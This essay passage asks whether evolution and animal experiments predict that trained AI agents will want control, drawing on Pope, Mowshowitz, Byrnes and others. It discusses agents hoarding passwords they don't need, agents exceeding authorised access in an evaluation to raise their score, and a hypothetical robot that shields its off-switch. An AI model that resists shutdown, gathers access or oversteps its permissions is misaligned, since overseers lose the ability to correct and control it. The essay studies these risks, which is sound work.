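Evolution gives feedback very rarely. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates for every evolutionary step. Evolution also doesn't intervene when an animal learns something that will leave it with fewer descendants, whereas developers can correct an agent throughout its training.

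Rare feedback could favour a general desire for control. Suppose taking control helps an agent in nine situations out of ten and does equal harm in the tenth. A process that responds only to the total outcome will favour an agent that always takes control rather than one that never does. A trainer who gives feedback on every situation can teach the agent to take control in the nine and refrain in the tenth, as long as the agent can tell the situations apart.

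Training feedback is not always this detailed. An agent that spends hours on a programming task might receive a single score at the end. That score reinforces whatever the agent did along the way, which could include collecting passwords it didn't need.

Pope also argues that a modern human is more like a new AI system trained on new data than one trained in one environment and then used in another, as is commonly thought, because each person learns from scratch in the modern world. Individuals who learned in one place and were tested in another are therefore better evidence of whether a desire for control carries over to new situations. The immunised dogs, for example, learned to escape shocks in one apparatus and then kept pressing useless panels in another. Their persistence carried over, but it may or may not have involved wanting control.

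The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this is little comfort. If everything depends on the details of training, and developers keep training more capable systems in new ways, the results could keep changing too. Pope replied that the objection baffled him, since a system's values could hardly come from anywhere but its training. They can both be right, because developers can know that values come from training without knowing which values a new method will produce.

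### Drives with surprising results

Byrnes imagines a designer, Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to reproduce successfully. She gives them an aversion to pain, a taste for sweet food and an interest in novelty, tests them in Africa, then leaves them alone until 2025. Each drive was a sensible choice, but when she returns, she finds people taking birth control pills, drinking Coca-Cola and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

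A developer who gives an agent a bonus for control could be surprised in the same way. The bonus might work well in a simulated world where the agent can control only blocks and doors, but have quite different results once the agent can send emails and spend money. Byrnes thinks that some of the built-in drives LeCun has proposed for future AI would lead to "callous power-seeking behavior".

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) is more positive about the human case, arguing that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own standard. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional, so whether she would be pleased depends on which goals one gives her, but his point is that she would be surprised.

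Ev was also away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems and step in. Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a big difference, but he doubts that people could keep up with AI systems that continually develop and build on their own ideas. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* treats the story of Ev's long absence as a way to reconcile the comparison with evolution and Pope's objections to it. If the comparison depends on how long a learner develops without correction, an agent that people check every minute is much less like Ev's humans than one that works alone for a month.

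### Control over oneself and power over others

Wanting control over one's own circumstances is different from wanting power over other individuals. Most of the experiments on control test whether subjects want to control their own situation, as when a rat ends its own shock or a monkey sets the order of its tasks. The delegation experiments showed that people can be less willing to make an unappealing decision when it affects someone else.

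People may seek powerful positions for influence over others or for autonomy. A senior manager usually has more of both, so ambition alone doesn't reveal which attracts her. If the pay and hours were the same, someone who mainly wants autonomy should prefer working unsupervised with no staff to managing ten people under a strict boss, and someone who mainly wants influence should prefer the reverse.

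Female elephants presumably benefit as much as males from controlling where they go and what they eat, yet they don't form clear hierarchies. A desire for control therefore need not become a desire to dominate, and any claim that it does needs separate evidence.

But an agent that wanted only autonomy could still be a problem. In the 2019 debate, Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could avoid being switched off without killing anyone, by putting a force field around the switch. Russell replied that researchers were trying to avoid this too. People could no longer stop such a robot, even if it ruled nobody. Most people would defend an adult's right to live without interference, but interfering with a machine may be the only way to correct its mistakes.

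### What the analogy would predict

If the analogy holds, trained agents should share the limits of animals' desire for control as well as the desire itself. Pigeons only slightly prefer having a free choice, and recent experience can change that preference. Cats generally prefer free food to food they have to work for, and people often delegate decisions they dread.

An agent with similar preferences would keep its options open when it lost little by doing so, but would give them up for a modest reward.

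However, even a weak preference for control could give an agent a lot of control over time. For example, an agent that keeps passwords whenever doing so doesn't reduce its reward could work on 1,000 computer systems and end up with access to all of them.

The limits on the desire for control might also not apply to machines. Rats stop preferring earned food when the work gets too hard, and people delegate partly to avoid blame, but a computer program may have no reason to care about effort or blame. However, if machines are different enough from animals to lack these limits, they may also lack the desire for control.

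### How much evolution can tell us

In 2022, Pope roughly estimated how much weight different kinds of evidence should get in predicting the values that training produces. He gave evolution about 4%, human learning about 60%, and everything else, including results from machine learning, about 36%. He described the estimate as "not very deeply considered" and later shifted much of the weight to machine learning. One of his reasons for giving evolution so little weight was that the human species evolved only once, while billions of people have each learned their own values.

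Finding a preference for choice in more species adds only limited evidence that trained agents will develop one. Pigeons, rats and monkeys may have inherited the preference from a common ancestor, in which case they aren't independent examples. Even if a hundred species had each evolved it separately, that would mainly be evidence about evolution, and it would still be unclear whether training has the same effect.

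Animals' desire for control is evidence for the general claim that any process that selects for success at many tasks tends to produce such a desire. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely animals were to evolve the desire even if the claim is false. They might have evolved it for reasons specific to animals, perhaps because genes can specify only simple drives. As an invented example, suppose the claim starts with a probability of 50%, and animals had a 90% chance of evolving the desire if it is true. If they had a 60% chance when the claim is false, learning that animals want control raises the claim's probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If they had only a 10% chance, the probability rises to 90%.

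Pope and Mowshowitz have a similar disagreement about whether evolution's failure to make people pursue genetic fitness is evidence about AI. Mowshowitz argues that if people did consciously pursue it, everyone would be more optimistic about AI, so the fact that they don't must be some reason for less optimism. He is right in principle, but Pope thinks it was nearly impossible that people would pursue it. If so, the fact that they don't should hardly change how optimistic we are about AI.

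The essay *The evolution argument sucks* makes the more practical objection that researchers can now study trained AI systems directly, so broad analogies should count for much less than they did in 2005. Similarly, someone estimating the casualties of a particular war would not rely on the average for all wars if they had direct information about that one. The essay accepts evolution only as evidence for the weak conclusion that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from what the process selected for. One commenter defends evolution as an illustration of the wider point that a good score in training doesn't reveal how a system achieved it or how it will behave elsewhere.

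Direct evidence on control in trained agents is still limited. The agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need is a small example of a means that seems to have become an end. By contrast, the agents that exceeded their authorised access during an evaluation seem to have used the extra access as a means to a better score.

A version of the two-stage experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers would need agents trained without human writing, because a language model might favour choice only because it imitates people. They could train one group on many tasks in which having more options usually helps, and another on equally varied tasks in which it never does, without giving either group a bonus for control. Both groups would then choose between a free side and a forced side that gives slightly more reward. The rewards would have to be certain and familiar, since noisy estimates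 can make the free side look better than it is.

The comparison with evolution would deserve more weight if the only agents that gave up reward for a free choice were those that had benefited from having options, and if they kept doing so through long further training in which it gained them nothing. It would deserve less weight if they switched to the forced side as soon as they learned that it gave more reward.
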